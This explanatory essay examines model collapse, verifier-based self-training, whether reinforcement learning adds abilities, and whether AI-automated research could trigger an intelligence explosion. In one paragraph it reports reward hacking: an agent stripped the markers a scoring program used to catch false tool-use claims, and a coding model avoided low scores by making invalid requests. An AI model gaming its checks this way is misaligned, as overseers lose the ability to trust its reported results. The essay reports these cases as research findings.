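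Some people still claim that model collapse is unavoidable. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* concludes that models need a constant supply of human-written data. One reader replied that a model doesn't deteriorate if nobody trains it, that developers select their training data carefully, and that they can go back to the previous version if training goes wrong. Another asked whose intelligence it is if people have to select the data. That is a fair question about data chosen by hand, but it has less force when an automated test selects the data.

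### Zenil's argument and its assumptions

Hackaday's article relies on a mathematical argument. In its January version, Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, claims to prove that self-training must end in collapse once the supply of outside data dries up. He describes each round by

training data = α · P + (1 − α) · Q

Here P is the distribution of real data, Q is the current model's output, and α is the share of new data that comes from the real world. If α stays above zero and the model can fit its data perfectly, the model converges on P. If α is zero, each generation loses some diversity. If α shrinks toward zero, small errors go uncorrected and the model drifts away from P.

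Zenil also uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If Q is the model's only source of information about P, further processing of Q cannot increase that information, just as copying a photocopy cannot recover a blurred word.

The mathematics describes a model that imitates its own output without selection, but STaR selects which outputs the model imitates. A model that is right 20% of the time will stay at about 20% if it imitates all its answers, but right answers become more common if it imitates only those that pass a check. The check adds information not in Q. Even without a check, a shrinking share of real data need not cause collapse. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each generation's output to a growing training set, that share also fell toward zero, yet the errors stayed small. Each of their new models learned from the output of all the earlier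 ones, whereas Zenil's learn only from the latest.

He also measures improvement by how closely the model matches P, which is the wrong target for some purposes. AlphaZero would have been a weaker player if it had matched human games more closely. The data-processing inequality has a similar limit. A proof adds no information to the axioms in the inequality's technical sense, but a system that learns to find the proof can do something it couldn't do before.

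In the January version of his paper, Zenil answered the example of AlphaZero by saying it depends on a perfect verifier, which doesn't exist for open-ended subjects. He has since retitled the paper and narrowed its claim. He now exempts systems that play formal games, submit proofs to a sound checker, time their code on a trusted test or carry out experiments, and says that a highly autonomous system could still seek outside evidence. In the narrower claim, he rejects the inference that a model will keep improving merely by generating text and retraining on it.

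His own experiment shows how much difference a check makes. Small learning systems had to work out the hidden rules behind sequences and then continue the sequences. After 14 rounds, a system that learned only from its own output continued them correctly 53.8% of the time and had identified 2.1% of the rules. A system that could check against the true sequence at random points reached 99% and identified 87.5% of the rules. A system that chose which points to check reached 100% on both measures. The first system's failure is unsurprising, since it never received any new facts about the rules. But its answers always agreed with the evidence it had accepted, so self-consistency does not show that a system is improving.

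### When checking is hard

Self-improvement methods work best when checking an answer is easier than finding it. Most people would need several minutes and some paper to find the two prime factors of 8,051, but checking that 83 × 97 equals 8,051 takes one multiplication. No comparable check exists for an essay or an economic policy, and experts may disagree about the result for years.

A flawed verifier does more damage on harder problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If a model gives 1,000 answers and 20% are right, the verifier accepts 200 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the accepted answers are right. If only 1% are right, it accepts 10 right answers and about 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are right. Training on the accepted answers would then mostly teach the model the kinds of mistakes the verifier misses.

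Developers can use another language model as the verifier, but it may miss the same errors as the model it checks. Zenil compared the predictions of 26 model versions on simple number sequences. Versions from the same family differed from his reference predictions in more similar ways than versions from different families. He calls this finding exploratory because he chose that comparison after seeing an earlier result.

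Systems can also satisfy a check without doing what it was meant to measure. Sakana AI, where some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's creators worked, reported a side experiment meant to stop agents from falsely claiming that they had used tools. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims. The researchers noticed because they kept a record of every change to the code. Cursor's engineers similarly found that their coding model avoided low scores by making invalid requests. A self-improving system therefore needs checks that it can't rewrite in its own favour and that keep working as it becomes more capable.

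### Whether training adds abilities

Even with a good verifier, it is disputed what the model gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this training mostly makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find. They use a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

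| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average solved with 1 attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average solved with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the untrained model does better with 128 because it can still occasionally solve problem B. Training has concentrated the model's attempts on methods that often worked and made it stop using one that rarely did.

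Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics test, a model with 32 billion parameters, given 128 attempts at each problem, solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after.

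With enough attempts, a model might guess a numerical answer, so the researchers also read some of the reasoning. In one set of very hard questions, there were 25 that the untrained model occasionally answered correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Guessing is even less of a problem in programming, where an answer has to pass a series of tests. The untrained models also gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' reasoning. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning did extend what it could solve.

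Later studies dispute whether this limit is permanent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts pass@k as the measure and traces the limit to the training signal, since a problem the model never solves gives it no successful attempt to learn from. The paper argues that a curriculum, in which easier problems prepare the model for harder ones, can take it beyond what it could originally solve. STaR's hints also produce successful attempts on problems the model can't yet solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that its original version never solved. The findings of Yue and colleagues therefore probably apply more to the training methods they tested than to reinforcement learning in general.

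Whether an ability counts as new or only more reliable also depends on how many attempts we allow. Language models give some probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts even an untrained network would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and consider only practical numbers of attempts. AlphaZero's network also gave some probability to every legal move before training, so all the games it later won were already possible, but nobody would say it could play chess well at that point.

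Greater reliability can determine whether a model completes a long task, because small errors add up, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If training raises a model's success rate on each of 100 steps from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing the whole task rises from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. A pass@k test of the single steps would show no new ability, since the model could already do each of them, but only the trained model could finish the task in a practical number of attempts.

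## Whether progress depends on self-improvement

The claim that AI cannot progress unless it improves itself is easily confused with two others. Some people think that a system must improve itself to count as intelligent. Others, following Good, think that self-improvement would be enough to make AI progress faster and faster. Each claim could be true even if the other two were false, and the evidence for each is different.

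### People don't redesign their brains

If intelligence required a being to redesign itself, people would not be intelligent. Nobody has rebuilt their own brain. Human brains have probably changed little in tens of thousands of years, but what people can do with them has changed enormously. A ten-year-old can work out 17 × 24 on paper because she has learned a way of writing numbers that began in India some 1,500 years ago. A clever Roman, who wrote the same numbers as XVII and XXIV, needed a counting board. James Flynn found that average IQ test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Genes can't change that fast, so schooling and better health are more likely explanations.

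A critic could answer that learning is self-improvement, because the girl's own efforts changed her brain. In that broad sense, some AI systems also improve themselves, such as the models that STaR trained on their own correct answers. The girl also had help from a teacher and from the people who invented the numerals, but such help, like inherited tools, doesn't count against the intelligence of a person or a model.

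Molaison's case suggests that a person doesn't have to keep improving to be intelligent either. Of the definitions discussed earlier, Chollet's comes closest to supporting the claim, because it requires a system to acquire new skills efficiently. But a system that learned every new game quickly would score highly under that definition even if it never got quicker at learning.

### Progress under human direction

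AI developers have improved their models mostly by using more computing and using it more efficiently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by about two-thirds each year. If training runs grow fourfold a year and each unit of computing achieves three times as much, effective computing grows twelvefold a year.

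Estimates of efficiency gains vary considerably because researchers usually infer them from the improvement that extra computing doesn't explain. More recent estimates for the whole development process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind these gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that before Claude Code's release in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. Meanwhile, the leading companies were doubling or tripling their staff every year.

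Epoch AI also combines 37 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend in the index to early 2024. AI progress therefore sped up about a year before Claude Code was released, while AI systems were doing little of the research. This means the view that AI can't progress without improving itself is false for the past.

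Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but this is weak evidence that computers improve themselves. As Cunningham and colleagues note, nearly every technology helps people make better versions of it. Steelmakers use steel machinery, for example, and nobody concludes that steel improves itself.

### Why human direction might stop being enough

Past progress may be a poor guide to the future if the things that drove it are running out. One of them is text written by people. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text existed, and that developers would probably use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if their training sets kept growing. The total is only 20 times the 15 trillion tokens that developers had already used to train one small model.

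David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people cannot take AI much further in fields such as mathematics, programming and science. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on what happens in the world instead of a human rater's opinion. A fitness assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. They cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

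If Silver and Sutton are right, progress will come to depend on self-improvement in the sense that systems will learn from their own attempts. It won't necessarily depend on AI systems designing their successors. People designed AlphaProof and the procedure that trained it.

People can still produce useful data. Developers pay experts to write new problems and build practice environments for agents, and Cunningham and colleagues think the supply of this material may be easier to expand than that of ordinary text. They also cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps developers get more out of the data they already have. The researcher Beren Millidge thinks this progress mostly consists of better data. If so, some of the gains can't be repeated, because a developer can remove the bad pages from a collection of web text only once.

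Money and people set firmer limits. If the largest training run cost $1 billion and the cost tripled every year, a single run would cost more than the world's annual output within 11 years. If 5,000 people worked on the most advanced models and their number tripled every year, after 13 years the field would need nearly everyone on Earth. Economists have found that in industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress takes more and more research effort because the remaining ideas get harder to find.

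A more defensible version of the critic's claim is that AI may not be able to keep progressing *at its present rate* unless AI systems do much of the research. That could well be true. But a fixed number of human researchers would still discover things, only more slowly, and AI systems doing research would still be limited by chips, electricity and money.

### Returns to research

Whether AI research done by AI would make progress accelerate depends on how much progress extra research brings. Researchers measure this by r, the number of times software capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software capability means how much a developer can get out of a fixed amount of computing. If r = 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as good. If r = 0.5, the total has to quadruple to make the software twice as good.

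Suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount it does each month grows in proportion to its capability.

1. To double capability again, it has to do 2^(1/r) times as much research as it did for the last doubling.
2. It now works twice as fast as it did then.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

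| r | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. At r = 0.5 it slows down, even though AI does all the research and keeps getting better at it. So full automation is not enough for the intelligence explosion that Good thought would follow. At r = 2 the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, which is absurd, so it must stop applying before then.

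The best-known recent argument that r may be high enough comes from a September 2026 paper. Its writers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, says that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced models, and that copies of a capable AI researcher could add the equivalent of millions more.

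The journalist 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, reports that the paper cites central estimates of r between about 1.2 and 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. The paper calculates that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if research is fully automated and returns stay at that level.

The result depends heavily on where r falls in that range. With the simple formula and a first doubling of six months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 19 months if r is 1.9, but only after about four years if r is 1.2. Nobody knows r precisely enough to choose between these values. Researchers have to estimate past effort from rough substitutes such as the number of published papers, and a count of language-processing papers leaves out ideas that came from other parts of AI.

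### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts researchers but leaves out experiments, which AI research also needs and which take a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and that most of the rest went to experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, many of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

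Better methods may also depend on bigger machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training had been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing at all until T goes up too. However, developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. If computing stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need it.

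AI might also be able to improve only some parts of the work. Suppose that training has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Training then costs about half as much, and further work on that stage would save almost nothing. Some improvements also have a ceiling. A program that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can only become twice as fast. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" that may not last.

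They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems could quickly get better at work that is easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and use that skill to improve their own training, but make much less progress elsewhere. This acceleration would be real, but many people outside software and mathematics might hardly notice it.

The formula leaves out the extra money that more capable AI earns, which pays for more chips and data. If this effect were strong enough, progress could accelerate even with r below 1, though chip factories and power stations take years to build.

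Hinton and his co-authors recognise several of these obstacles. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they say hardware limits, the difficulty of automating everything and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. GovAI adds that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could be strong enough to overcome these problems.

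### How much of the research AI does

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, and that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code.

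Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a research institute that tests AI models, is more sceptical of surveys like this. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which discusses an Anthropic report from February, refers to METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

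Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The improvement is impressive, but the goal and the checks were fixed in advance, and the company warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was.

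Another study left more to the agents. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and they designed all the experiments themselves. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best result the stronger model could achieve. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

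Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The results show that Claude can often avoid a mistake a researcher made, but not that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

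Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, replies that Anthropic has shown "just faster coding", entirely under human control, and that AGI will need new ideas. The supervision experiment involved more than faster coding, but he is right that humans were in control. Anthropic argues that big new ideas, such as the transformer, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a system without much originality could still do a lot of useful research.

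Later figures are higher. GovAI reports that by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, and the company acknowledges using its own models to make the ratings.

A rise from 1% to 26% does not necessarily mean that research is going much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the remaining 74% took as long as before, the whole would be finished about 1.35 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. In practice AI also helps with the other 74%, so the gain could be larger. But Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it and review has become a bottleneck.

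OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work people hand over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. It also includes the time agents spend on approaches that fail.

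OpenAI's other figures show how much the agents still depend on people. Over the previous six months, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes its researchers also had much more computing power.

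### Whether progress has accelerated again

If AI systems were already greatly speeding up research, AI should be improving faster. Anthropic says it is, citing the length of the tasks models can complete, which has been doubling about every four months instead of every seven as it did earlier. But the change in the trend doesn't show its cause. The faster rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index began before coding agents were in wide use, and the index has risen fairly steadily since then. In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, it has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Todd concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

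The index could miss the start of an acceleration, because most of the increase in Anthropic's automation figure happened within five months and better research takes time to produce a better model. Progress is also getting harder to measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that models now reach top scores within months on tests that researchers had expected to last for years.

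Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate how close AI is to what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding people and computing. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration requires the product to be greater than 1:

return to research × extra research per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms

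They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index and put the third quantity at about 6.5. They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. This corresponds to r = 1, a little below the range in the paper by Hinton and his co-authors. With these values, the product is greater than 1 only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

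They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code. If AI made little difference to productivity in early 2025 and now multiplies it by four, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, those 16 points would have had to multiply researchers' productivity by more than nine.

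By this calculation, AI has not reached self-sustaining acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues think that each point is becoming more valuable and do not rule out that it will happen soon. They call the calculation very rough, and different estimates would change the result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest recent estimate, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so 9% is enough. But the fourfold gain in productivity is probably too high, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A smaller productivity gain or faster growth in research effort would make acceleration look further away.

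AI could accelerate research substantially before it can do all of it, a possibility that METR criticises Anthropic's February report for overlooking. In August 2025, METR asked experts how likely it was that the growth of effective computing, which combines computing with better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among a group of forecasters with good records.

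Better data would narrow the disagreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop held by the Georgetown University research centre, finds that existing evidence is not enough to forecast how automated research will develop. It also says that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Cunningham and colleagues list some figures that companies could publish fairly easily, including how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of their technical advances AI systems produced.
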